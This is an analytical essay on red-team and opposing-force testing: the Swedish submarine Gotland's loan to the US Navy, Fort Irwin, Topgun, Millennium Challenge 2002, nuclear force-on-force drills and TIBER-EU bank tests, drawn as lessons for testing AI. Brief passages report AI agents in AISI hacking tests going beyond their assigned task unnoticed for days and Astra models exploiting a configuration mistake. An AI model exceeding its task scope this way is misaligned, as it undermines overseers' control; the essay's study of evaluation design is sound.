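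The Americans already had some experience with this technology. They had noticed how hard the Gotland's sister ship, HMS Halland, was to find when it trained in the Mediterranean in 2000.

### How the loan came about, and who paid

The following year, the head of the US Navy's research centre talked to Sweden's defence attaché in Washington, Rear Admiral Bertil Björkman, about joint exercises. Björkman took this as an indirect request, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *I am a Goth, mind the horn* (2008). He went home, consulted the government and the military leadership in great secrecy, and came back with permission to negotiate. Agreeing the conditions took about 15 months.

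The US Navy proposed a one-year loan in 2004, according to the Polish defence press article *Gotland zatopił amerykańską flotę Pacyfiku* (Altair, 2007). The Swedish government agreed that October (Cavas, *Swedes To Say Farewell to San Diego*, 2007), and the two navies signed a memorandum of understanding on 21 March 2005. The submarine would be "Swedish-flagged, commanded, manned and operated", according to the US Navy's announcement, preserved as *U.S., Swedish Navies Sign Agreement to Bilaterally Train on State-of-the-Art Sub* (Naval Submarine League, 2005). Americans could come aboard as riders and observers.

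The US Navy paid for everything, and the U.S. Naval Institute put the cost of the first year at $17.5 million. The Gotland spent about 160 days at sea that year, so each of those days cost the Americans roughly $110,000. The Institute called the arrangement a lease. Peter Östbring, who led the Swedish contingent, preferred "bilateral cooperation", with the Americans reimbursing Sweden for the extra costs of operating so far from home. His description fits better because the US Navy never commanded the submarine.

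It is unclear how many days Sweden had promised. Cavas reports a contract for up to 120 days a year, whereas Östbring spoke of up to 160 in the first year. The submarine provided at least 250 days over the two years. The South American navies in DESI had together provided a little over 450 in five years.

By April 2006 the US Navy wanted to keep the submarine for another year, and the Swedish submarine flotilla had already asked its government for permission, according to *US Navy to continue hunt for Swedish sub* (2006). The government agreed to the extension and to exercises with the Canadian and Australian navies, according to an announcement by the submarine's builder, Kockums, in DefenceTalk's *Gotland Submarine Extends US Stay for Another Year* (2006).

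In February 2007 the two countries decided to end the loan, and the US Navy began negotiating with Chile for a replacement. The Navy still borrows submarines this way. The Chilean submarine Thomson arrived in San Diego in August 2025 for about five months, according to Army Recognition's *Chile leverages US exercise to enhance regional deterrence and submarine warfare skills* (2025).

### What the Gotland did in the Pacific

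The Gotland usually acted as an opposing force. Its opponents included patrol aircraft, helicopters, nuclear submarines and carrier strike groups (an aircraft carrier and its escorts). Sometimes it changed sides during an exercise. When it trained with the carrier USS Ronald Reagan from 6 to 16 December 2005, it began as an enemy, then gathered intelligence for the strike group as a friendly submarine, and then became an enemy again. This account comes from a US 3rd Fleet press release, which Marine Link published as *Swedish Submarine Plays Important Role in Joint Training* (2005).

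Neither navy seems to have published how many strike groups trained against the submarine. Commander Dan Bacon of the 3rd Fleet told Cavas that he thought every West Coast strike group had been given a chance to. He said a group was normally lucky to get one or two exercises with a foreign diesel submarine while on deployment.

The Americans found the submarine very hard to locate. Jan Westas, one of its captains, said so during the loan, and *Ubåt typ Gotland*, a Swedish Armed Forces fact sheet, says the same. Neither navy has released figures for how often the Americans located it, so it is impossible to tell how much they improved over the two years.

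The deep water off California may have helped the US forces hunting the submarine. Swedish crews train in the Baltic, which is seldom more than 100 metres deep, and are used to hiding near the bottom. The sea floor off California could be thousands of metres down, far deeper than the submarine could dive. The US Navy was most worried about quiet submarines near coasts, and the Naval Institute expected the planned coastal exercises to be much harder for the Navy.

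However, the Gotland had an advanced engine and an experienced crew, which made it a better opponent than most. A strike group that lost to it would not necessarily lose to a diesel submarine from Iran or North Korea, so the loan was better suited to training against a difficult enemy than to predicting how a particular war would go.

### The photograph of the Ronald Reagan

In the best-known story about the loan, the Gotland slipped past the Reagan's escorts and "sank" the carrier. The official accounts confirm only that the two vessels took part in the same exercises. Neither the 3rd Fleet's release nor the Swedish Armed Forces' 2008 article mentions a photograph or a sinking, although Björkman told the Swedish writer the mission had been "outstanding PR".

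The photograph appears in Altair's article from December 2007, which draws on the Swedish press. According to the article, the Gotland got close enough to a carrier to fire four heavy torpedoes but took pictures through its periscope instead. Altair names the Reagan among the simulated sinkings but does not date the attack. It could plausibly have happened during the December 2005 exercise, but this is a guess.

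The story grew in later versions. The War Zone's *Sweden’s Notorious Little Carrier Killing Sub Just Got Some Major Upgrades* reports that the submarine made several undetected attack runs on the Reagan. It gives no source for this, though it cites rumours and an unnamed contact for other parts of its account. In The National Interest's *'Multiple Virtual Torpedo Hits'*, the attack becomes a series of simulated hits. 19FortyFive's *$6 Billion Aircraft Carrier Sunk by $100 Million Sub* adds that the incident forced the US Navy to lease the submarine, but the navies had already signed the agreement that brought the Gotland to San Diego. At most, its success encouraged the Americans to ask for a second year.

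The photograph is believable because it fits what both navies said about how hard the submarine was to find. Official silence is weak evidence against it, since the US Navy had little reason to advertise the episode. But the photograph would show only that the submarine got close, not that every escort had missed it or that real torpedoes would have sunk the carrier.

Sweden also had submarines to sell. Kockums praised the submarine's performance in DefenceTalk's *HMS Gotland's Stirling propulsion system basis of success in the USA*. Before the submarine arrived, *Swedish boat will help navy fight quiet submarines* (2005), an article in the Naval Institute's magazine, suggested that the loan might strengthen the case for the United States to acquire such vessels.

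### What each navy could learn about the other

A submarine's sound signature is the pattern of noise that lets sonar operators recognise it. The Americans had two years to record the Gotland, and good recordings would have given them a much better chance of finding it or its two sister ships in future. The US Navy's announcement listed its sonar operators' skill at analysing sound among the main things the exercises would assess.

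Sweden could learn how well American sonar worked against a quiet submarine, because the Gotland's crew knew where they had been and could often tell whether anyone had reacted. In DESI, the Americans also give lending navies their results and reconstructions of the exercises. They may have done the same for Sweden, but neither navy appears to have said so.

| Secret | How the other navy could learn it | Protection on record |
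|---|---|---|
| Sweden: the submarine's sound | Recordings by American ships, aircraft and submarines | Possibly a device that added noise |
| Sweden: how the crew used the submarine | American riders and observers on board | Swedish command of the vessel |
| United States: how well its sonar worked | The crew's own observations, and any results the Americans shared | Only the general secrecy agreement |
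| United States: how it protected a carrier | Swedish officers visiting American vessels | Only the general secrecy agreement |

Each navy was generous in letting the other's officers visit. Östbring went aboard a carrier during the December exercise and watched the staff who coordinated its protection, even though his own submarine was playing the enemy for much of the exercise. Another Swedish officer, Paula Wallenburg, joined the American submarine USS Jefferson City as an observer.

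The general secrecy agreement was already in place when the Gotland arrived. The two governments exchanged letters on protecting military information in December 1981, and the Government of Sweden's *Avtal om försvarssamarbete mellan Sverige och USA*, a later defence agreement, confirms that the secrecy agreement came into force that month. But the public accounts of the loan contain no specific rules on who could keep the sonar recordings, for how long, or whether they could pass them on. These questions became more pressing in the second year, when Canadian and Australian units could also listen.

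The noise device is the most interesting possible safeguard. According to Altair, the Swedish flotilla's press office confirmed that Sweden had fitted a "noise augmentation unit" at the Americans' request, because they could not have begun the hunt without it. Östbring, however, said that the submarine was equipped as usual in all important respects, apart from changes to its radios. He was answering a question about preparations for the trip, so both statements could be true if Sweden fitted the unit after those preparations.

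Extra noise makes a submarine easier to find, but it can also hide the submarine's real sound. India's defence innovation programme, iDEX, wants noise units so that Indian submarines can exercise with friendly navies without revealing their signatures. It is not known whether Sweden had the same idea, and Altair gives only training as the reason. If the device was running when the Gotland approached the Reagan, the result was worse for the Americans than it looked, because a real enemy submarine would have been quieter.

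### Why the crew came too

The submarine would have been much less useful to the Americans without its Swedish crew. Fredrik Lindén, the captain who brought the Gotland home, credited its success partly to tactics that the Swedish navy had developed over a century. The crew had only around 30 people, and each officer did several jobs. Wallenburg, for example, ran one of the watches and was in charge of torpedo fire control. Only specially trained people could handle the liquid oxygen safely. An American crew would have needed a long time to learn all this, and might still have fought the way its opponents expected.

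Sweden also gained from the arrangement. Nygards (2007), in *Lieutenant Commander Fredrik Linden Commanding Officer, HMS Gotland*, describes training the crew in unfamiliar waters as part of the submarine's main mission. With a Swedish captain on board, Sweden could decide which equipment American visitors saw and refuse a manoeuvre that seemed unsafe. International law generally protects a foreign warship from search, even in a friendly port, so the Americans could not inspect the submarine without Sweden's permission.

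Swedish control caused some practical problems. For the first six months the Gotland had to use a type of radio that the US Navy had largely abandoned, and two American radio operators went to sea with it to keep it in touch with American forces. US customs rules on importing military equipment delayed its spare parts. Kockums once flew in 35 specialists for an overhaul that lasted several weeks.

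### Where the likeness to an AI test breaks

Sweden kept control of the Gotland during the loan. The submarine attacked US Navy ships from outside, as an enemy would, without the Navy having to hand over its sonar design or switch off its defences. An AI developer has to expose its own system to the red team, often with the safeguards disabled. It also risks losing the model itself if someone copies the weights, whereas a recording of the Gotland would only help someone find the submarine, not build one.

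The model in AISI's hacking tests is a closer counterpart to the Gotland, because it is the attacker and a simulated network takes the place of the fleet. The developer can keep the model's weights on its own computers, much as Sweden kept its submarine under its own flag. But the naval exercises mainly assessed the American forces hunting the Gotland, so Sweden could keep using it whatever the result. A hacking test assesses the model, and a bad result can delay or restrict its launch.

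The developer also doesn't send anyone to direct the model, whereas Sweden sent the Gotland with a captain. AISI's staff set the model's task, and in July 2026 they took up to three days to notice that agents had gone beyond it. The Gotland's crew would have known at once if the submarine had strayed from its exercise, and could have turned back.

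## Opposing forces in army and air training

The Gotland returned home after playing the enemy for two years, but the US Army has a permanent opposing force at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. A regiment based there fights mock battles against one visiting unit after another. American forces have trained this way for about half a century, so there is some evidence of whether it helps in a real war.

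### The resident enemy at Fort Irwin

The Army established its National Training Center there in October 1980, and the first battalions arrived a year later. At first, visiting troops split into two sides and fought each other. A resident opposing force took over the enemy role in January 1982. Its soldiers had all studied how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, fought, according to *The Origins and Development of the National Training Center, 1976-1984* (Chapman, 1992), an official Army history. They outnumbered the visitors and drove vehicles the Army had altered to look like Soviet tanks.

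Both sides fire lasers instead of ammunition, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits. This settles most arguments about who shot whom. The system works less well for artillery, because a laser beam can't drop behind a hill as a shell can. The Army later used equipment at its training centre in Germany that also simulated weapons that hit a whole area, as *USAREUR OpFor ~ Men In Black In 2014* describes.

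The referees, called observer-controllers, came from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command and belonged to neither unit in the fight. They followed the battle and, with the instruments, supplied the data for a review where the visiting unit learned what it had done well and badly. Its commander also took home guidance for further training. Recorded data makes these reviews hard to dispute, because a commander who wrongly believes that the tanks on the left arrived in time can see the mistake on a screen.

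The opposing force has only partial freedom. Major General Dean Cash, a former commander of the centre, said at a Pentagon briefing in September 2002 that the force's soldiers could think and act freely but that their commander was a "condition set", meaning part of the conditions that the centre creates for the visitors (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). A platoon leader in the resident regiment similarly told the U.S. Army's news service that the centre limits the force's size and capabilities but not its tactics.

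Chapman points to the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that the centre was worth its great cost. Training officials were confident that most of the soldiers the Army sent had trained at Fort Irwin, though not necessarily in the units they went to war with. But the United States had so many other advantages in that war that it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

### Better evidence from the air war over Vietnam

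The best evidence comes from the US Navy's Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, which opened in late 1968. American fighters had been doing badly against North Vietnamese MiGs. Topgun trained crews against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance, and its graduates then taught their own squadrons. A pause in the bombing of North Vietnam from 1968 to 1972 gave the Navy time to spread the training before its crews met the MiGs again. The Air Force changed its training too late to affect the war, so it is a rough comparison.

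| Period | Navy F-4 fighters: MiGs shot down / aircraft lost | Air Force: MiGs shot down / aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 3 / 6 (October 1967 to October 1968) | 27 / 24 (October 1967 to March 1968) |
| January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 / 2 | 48 / 24 |

CSBA's *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* (2008) describes the Navy's change as a 24-fold improvement and credits most of it to Topgun. The change is too large to be luck, but the 24-fold figure overstates Topgun's effect. The Navy acted because its results had become unusually bad, and such results tend to recover somewhat by themselves. By July 1966, Navy pilots had shot down nine MiGs for three losses. Measured from that ratio, the improvement was about fourfold.

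The two services also differed in their missiles and in how they rotated crews. The Navy's newest heat-seeking missile scored 23 kills in 50 shots, while the Air Force's equivalent scored four in 31 attempted launches. Navy pilots returned for several tours, whereas the Air Force kept replacing experienced crews with new ones. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) describes these differences but concludes that training was probably the most important. Air Force crews, who had little reason to flatter a rival service, also attributed the Navy's success to training in interviews after the war.

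Angevine also describes what happens when nobody plays the enemy properly. Tests before the war had indicated a 71% hit rate for the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile. Between 1965 and 1968, crews fired about 330 and got about 27 kills. Nearly all the tests had used drones that flew high and did not try to escape, and the testers had blamed failures on poor maintenance or a badly run test.

The Air Force set up its first aggressor squadron, a unit that flies as the enemy, in October 1972. In November 1975 it began Red Flag, a series of large exercises in Nevada that use these squadrons. Officers had noticed that most losses happened during a pilot's first ten combat missions, so they designed Red Flag to give pilots the equivalent of those missions in about two weeks.

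This kind of training is dangerous. The Air Force cut its annual aircraft losses from 824 in 1951 to 262 in 1965, partly by strictly limiting how pilots could manoeuvre in practice fights. Those limits saved lives in peacetime but left crews badly prepared for combat.

### Allied troops in the enemy's ranks

The US Army's training centre at Hohenfels, in Germany, also has a resident opposing force, but allies often join it. In a 2018 exercise, fewer than 1,000 American and other NATO soldiers fought together as the enemy against more than 3,000, according to *Small opposing force takes on a much larger element during Combined Resolve* (Lay, 2018). About 600 of the enemy soldiers came from the resident American battalion. That autumn, eight partner nations supplied troops for the enemy side in another exercise there, according to *Opposing force is interoperable; ready for Saber Junction 18*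 (Jackson, 2018).

Allies can bring equipment the resident battalion lacks. The battalion had been using modified troop carriers as tanks until Slovenian soldiers arrived with real ones. An American sergeant said this levels the battlefield "or tilts it even more in our favor" (DVIDS's *Slovenian troops team up with US Soldiers to play opposition forces*).

In October 2015 the American and German armies exchanged parts of their opposing forces. An American platoon spent two weeks under German command with the German army's opposing force at Letzlingen (U.S. Army's *Hohenfels' OPFOR Joins Bundeswehr*), and five German Leopard tanks went to Hohenfels in its place (U.S. Army's *Bundeswehr Soldiers Join Hohenfels' OPFOR* (2015)). Sweden, by contrast, had kept command of the Gotland throughout its loan. A platoon is easier to hand over than a submarine because it has fewer secrets and its hosts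 already know how to run an opposing force.

Ukraine can offer recent experience of war. Its drone crews played the enemy in Estonia's Hedgehog exercise in May 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about ten Ukrainians had "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. Those numbers depend heavily on the counting rules. A drone operator can prove that a vehicle was in view, but a referee has to decide whether jamming would have cut the drone's signal and whether the explosion would have stopped the vehicle. Without those rules, the figures are better evidence that the troops were easy to find than that every target hit would have been lost.

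### The surprise attack in Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous dispute over an opposing force began in July 2002, when the US military's Joint Forces Command ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge. Its main purpose was to test new ideas about fighting quickly with better information. Congress had ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with 13,500 real troops. The Blue side, which represented a US force in 2007, had to defeat a hostile commander in the Persian Gulf.

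Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the Red side. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had picked him for his deviousness and said just before the start that Red had "the ability to win here". Van Riper had reason to doubt this, because in the previous year's event the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. This history comes from *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior people involved.

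Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper struck first. To avoid interception, Red sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights. Red's forces fired missiles from land, low-flying aircraft and commercial ships, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. The attack sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

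Kernan later argued that the simulation had exaggerated the losses. The real ships taking part had to stay in training lanes near the coast. The computer moved the virtual fleet to match, so it sat within sight of the enemy instead of beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences because they kept shooting at simulated civilian traffic.

Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), covers a different fault, in which Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched by Red's aircraft. A retired naval officer therefore recalculated the result without any hits from Red's air-launched missiles, and Blue lost only one fewer ship. This check is useful, but it doesn't address Kernan's point about where the ships were.

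Blue's failure to see the attack coming is harder to blame on the computer. The day before, Red had flown a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue had not reacted. Cash, who could see both sides, said he knew about the attack in advance and wondered why Blue's staff had missed it. He concluded that the intelligence method they were testing had failed.

### The restart and the new limits

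Kernan ordered the controllers to refloat the fleet. They left four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. In Zenko's account, Kernan gave the order because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise an invasion and had transport for only 36 hours. But according to a Washington Post article carried by The Spokesman-Review, the adjudicator had ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war.

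A referee who thinks a result is unrealistic should correct it, but one who only needs the exercise to continue can restart it and let the result stand. According to Van Riper's report, the controllers chose the number of losses based on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". If so, their figure was not an estimate of the damage the attack would have done.

After the restart, the controllers repeatedly stopped Red from using its advantages.

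| What Red wanted | What the controllers did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| To shoot down an aircraft bringing Blue reinforcements | Refused | The computer running the deployment could not stop or change it |
| To fire on aircraft landing Blue troops | Forbade it | The live landing had to go ahead |
| To use chemical weapons against an invasion | Refused | It was out of character for Red's commander; later, Blue's response would be too secret to play |
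| To defend all four disputed islands | Told Red to surrender two | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| To keep its commander hidden | Scripted his movements until Blue killed him | Blue could not find him |

The rules for fighting at night changed twice in two days. Under one version, Red's land forces could not start a fight but Blue's could. From 29 July, the exercise director also sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

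His report concluded that the controllers had scripted the victory and that the event could count only as training. He gave copies to senior officers and got no response, but an email he had sent to colleagues reached the Army Times. The Pentagon declassified the report in April 2024 after a request from Nate Jones (National Security Archive, 2024).

### The organisers' defence

General Peter Pace, the second-highest officer in the US military, answered that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, which organisers may adjust to see what happens, while an exercise is closer to a free contest between two teams (Nextgov (2002)). Kernan added that Van Riper had focused on Red's fight and did not know all the limits on aircraft, ships and time. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, but he regretted promising "free play".

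This is a good defence of the restart. Sending thousands of troops home because a simulated fleet had sunk would have wasted their training, and Blue could still learn from a second attempt. Kernan's explanation for banning chemical weapons is reasonable too. In a real war, Blue would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the exercise schedule left no time to wait, and the troops could land only in certain training areas.

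It is a poor defence of the later scripting. An experiment can begin with artificial conditions, but its result can't be decided in advance. Telling Red to surrender two islands could help Blue's staff practise planning the next attack, but it could not show that the new ideas would have captured those islands.

Joint Forces Command's own final report supported Van Riper on this, acknowledging that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", as Zenko quotes it. Zenko also says officials had told the press that every major concept was a success. Kernan was more careful at the September briefing, where he said only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward. The method that had failed to predict Red's attack was not one of them. The organisers therefore learned from their defeat, although they didn't let it decide the exercise.

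### Choices in designing a fair fight

Fort Irwin and Millennium Challenge both limited the enemy, but at different times. Fort Irwin sets the size and equipment of its opposing force before a scenario begins and leaves the tactics to the soldiers. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers added limits after Red had begun to win, so no one could tell whether Blue's later success came from its ideas or from the new rules. Similarly, an AI tester can ban internet access before a test without invalidating the result, provided the tester reports the ban. A ban that the developer requests halfway through, after the model has done something alarming, is much more suspicious.

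CIMSEC's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 1* argues that scripted exercises are a sensible first step towards harder ones, but that the US Navy rarely moved on to them. For years its crews mostly trained in scripted events in which the opposing force usually had to lose. Crews can learn procedures that way, but they get little practice against an opponent who does something unexpected.

Someone must also have the power to restart an exercise. In Millennium Challenge, Kernan had that power, and his command had developed the ideas being tested. The controllers worked for the same command, which made it hard for them to overrule him. A safer rule would let the host ask for a restart but require the referee to record the first result permanently and score the second attempt separately. AI testers could do this more easily than an army, because they can run a model again without keeping troops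 waiting.

A commander who expects a defeat to end a career will want a weaker enemy or a forgiving referee. Similar pressures have led to staged results in civilian security. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, the Blue commander in Millennium Challenge, admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy" but soon received a fourth star. He later set up at least 20 red teams. One promotion doesn't prove that the Army always forgives defeat, and some exercises have formal consequences, such as Saber Junction 18, which was part of an American brigade's readiness certification. According to the U.S. Army, observers at Hohenfels have graded both sides, which gives the opposing force a reason to perform well too.

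The opposing force's own goal may be the hardest thing to get right. Van Riper thought the new ideas were dangerous and set out to win, partly to expose them. That made him a formidable enemy but gave him a stake in the result. The resident regiment at Fort Irwin has fought "every brigade that comes here for training", according to a sergeant quoted in *Unique, Uncommon, Unrepeatable* (Anwar, 2017). It knows the ground far better than any visitor. If the Army rewarded it only for winning, it could repeat whatever tactic had worked the month before, and visitors would mainly learn how to fight that regiment in that desert.

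Rewarding an opposing force only for teaching would carry the opposite risk, that it might hold back. Topgun's instructors do not seem to have done so. Angevine reports that Navy pilots returning from a second combat tour said fighting real MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good".

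## Mock attacks on nuclear sites and banks

American nuclear sites and European banks also test their defences with mock attacks, but they don't borrow the attackers from allies. The attackers at nuclear power plants have mostly been guards from the same industry, and large banks hire commercial testers. Attackers and defenders can therefore have the same employer or paying customer, so officials have had to write rules to keep them separate.

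### How a mock attack on a nuclear site works

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach vital equipment or nuclear material, and the site's guards try to stop it. Lasers and sensors register hits, as they do at Fort Irwin. The US Department of Energy holds these exercises at nuclear weapons sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a separate agency, has held them at commercial power plants since 1982.

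The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes the power plant exercises. NRC inspectors choose the equipment to attack, the mock attackers plan how to reach it, and the inspectors approve the plan. One set of guards keeps protecting the plant while another takes part in the exercise. Controllers stand at every guard post to enforce the rules, and the inspectors decide the result. The attackers are supposed to be as strong as the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat.

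The plant's operator learns the date about ten weeks in advance. The guards should not know which equipment the attackers will target or how they will reach it.

### The Y-12 test of June 2003

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked the Energy Department's inspector general for help.

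The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed the suspicion. The day before the test, two members of the guard force due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks. They denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. But the investigators watched the simulations too and saw that certain events would reveal which attack had begun. A guard who recognises an attack early can send people to the right building before the attackers arrive. The inspector general called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

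The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating dating back to the mid-1980s. Managers had allegedly told guards which building and wall the attackers would hit, in one case about three weeks ahead. Guards had followed the attackers on their preparatory tours of the site and parked trucks where they would provide cover. Managers had swapped in their best people or kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Some guards had taken the batteries out of their laser gear or smeared mud or Vaseline over the sensors so they could not be "killed".

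The evidence for this longer pattern is weaker than the evidence about the June test. The investigators found no documents to support it, and the two employees whom witnesses had named denied passing on secrets. The employees said that guards trained hardest for the most vulnerable places, which the tests also covered, so a colleague could mistake good preparation for cheating. That might explain some of the training, but it hardly explains the use of Vaseline, and the inspector general found the witnesses credible.

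Several companies had held the guard contract since the 1980s, so the problem was probably not limited to one of them. Wackenhut Services, which held it in 2003, helped plan the tests that its guards defended against, so it knew secret details in advance. It also had a reason to misuse them, because part of its pay depended on how the department rated its work. The inspector general recommended stronger barriers between planners and guards, and asked the department to consider whether one contractor should do both jobs.

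Wackenhut had already made it harder to bring in extra guards by noting where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. The site had also bought laser gear that could reconstruct each participant's actions, but nobody used this feature in the two tests the investigators reviewed.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reports that test materials leaked again at Y-12 in August 2012, during an inspection that followed a real security breach. According to the news article *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government had sent the test by encrypted email to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. The test then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The document was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test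 Key", but the email had not specifically told anyone to keep it secret.

### One company as guard and attacker

After trial exercises at power plants in 2003, the NRC concluded that the mock attackers were often not good enough and decided that the industry should train a standing team. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, gave the contract to the Wackenhut Corporation, the parent of the company that guarded Y-12. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest".

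Wackenhut and the NRC's leaders defended the arrangement on several grounds. The NRC designed the exercises and judged the results, so Wackenhut could not decide who won. Any security firm experienced enough for the job would probably be guarding some of the plants. The old system was arguably worse, because a plant's own guards sometimes played the attackers.

The industry also made three promises:

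- The head of the attack team would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its guard division.
- The team would recruit from all nuclear sites, including those that Wackenhut's competitors guarded. About a third of its members came from other firms.
- Nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked.

The NRC's control over the exercises is the best of these defences, but it does not guarantee that the attackers will try hard, because a team can follow an approved plan slowly. One NRC official wondered whether Wackenhut would attack plants guarded by its competitors more aggressively than those it guarded itself. To detect such problems, NRC contractors shadowed the attackers during the exercise. Inspectors also knew how long guards should take to reach their positions, so a guard who arrived too early would look suspicious.

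The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2006 that the precautions were reasonable but could not guarantee separation. The promises were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The heads of the attack team and the guard division still had the same boss. Investigators watched three exercises and saw no sign of cheating, but that is a small sample, and anyone inclined to cheat had good reason not to while investigators were watching.

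They were more worried about how the NRC handled its schedule. It had given some contractors test dates up to three years ahead. A plant operator's employee, on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute, may have told the operator when one of its plants would be tested. People also changed jobs and took what they knew with them. In March 2006 the head of the attack team, who was supposed to keep it separate from the guards, moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

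In June 2003 the Energy Department had also offered to supply the NRC with attackers, but NRC staff left this offer out of the written options they gave the commissioners. It might not have solved the problem, because the department would probably have used people from Wackenhut Services. That company did not guard any power plants, but its guards had seen the Y-12 simulations that same month.

### The 2005 law and the change of 2026

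The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to test security with force-on-force exercises at least every three years at the types of facility the NRC selects. The NRC must also mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results, but the law lets it decide what mitigation is necessary and does not forbid a guard company from supplying the attackers. Wackenhut was still managing the attack team in 2009, according to a fact sheet on the NRC website.

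The NRC's main safeguard has been to require a clear separation between the attackers' work and the guards', as a later NRC backgrounder explains. The NRC also limits how long the attackers have the scenarios. A 2026 NRC staff paper describes two weeks of inspection at the plant, in which the inspectors give the attackers the scenarios only at the end of the first week. The attackers cannot leak the scenarios before then, but plant staff who help with the planning could.

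The NRC is now giving up much of this control. On 3 April 2026, its commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028. Plants will then lead their own drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will also stop providing the mock attackers and the laser gear.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) attributes the change to 25 years of experience and says the new security inspections will use about half the resources of the old ones. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, published by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, the group's Edwin Lyman compared the future drills to professional wrestling.

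Lyman's comparison assumes that the plants will stage their results, which nobody can know yet. But an observer can easily miss a leaked plan or a half-hearted attack, and the plants will have more opportunity for both. The NRC's staff paper also reports that inspectors were still finding deficiencies in plants' performance despite many earlier exercises. Unless Congress changes the 2005 law, the NRC will have to explain how it prevents conflicts of interest when a plant runs both the attack and the defense. The commissioners have told staff to adjust oversight promptly if security gets significantly worse, but weaker tests would make a decline harder to notice.

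### How a European bank goes through a test

The European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework for realistic mock cyberattacks on financial companies, in 2018. Using it was voluntary, but since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the most important institutions to undergo similar tests, normally at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed binding rules, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to follow them.

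| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The bank proposes which critical functions to test | Up to 6 months from the official notice |
| Intelligence report | An outside firm works out who might attack the bank, and how | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Live attack | Testers attack the bank's working systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Replay | Testers and defenders go through the attack together | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |
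| Summary and repair plan | The bank reports its weaknesses and how it will fix them | Within 8 weeks of the authority's accepting both sides' reports |
| Attestation | The authority confirms that the test followed the rules | No fixed deadline |

A test takes about 14 months if it uses all the time allowed for paperwork and the attack is as short as the rules permit. Waiting for the authority's approvals adds to that.

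The test begins with a notice to a single contact at the bank. The bank then forms a control team, a small group of its own staff who manage the test and keep it secret. They may sign non-disclosure agreements, and everyone involved uses a code name for the bank. The defenders, known as the blue team, must not know that a test is coming.

Some members of the control team need to be senior enough to hear about serious security incidents. If the defenders notice the attack, they may want to call the police or warn other banks, and the control team has to stop them without revealing that the attack is a test.

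During scoping, the bank lists its critical functions, such as making payments, and the systems behind them. For each system in the test, it sets at least one "flag", a target the testers must try to reach or disrupt. A bank could leave out its weakest systems to get a flattering result, so it must explain why it excluded any critical function. Its board and the authority must both approve the scope.

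The intelligence firm then looks for what a real attacker could find out about the bank, including leaked passwords and information for sale on criminal websites. It proposes attacks based on groups that might target the bank, and the head of the control team selects at least three. One may be based on a future threat instead of a known one.

The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report weekly to the control team and the authority's test manager. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the next layer of defence. AISI's configuration mistake gave the Astra models something similar on the Zero Energy range. At a bank, the testers have to record each leg-up in their report, so readers can tell how far the testers got on their own.

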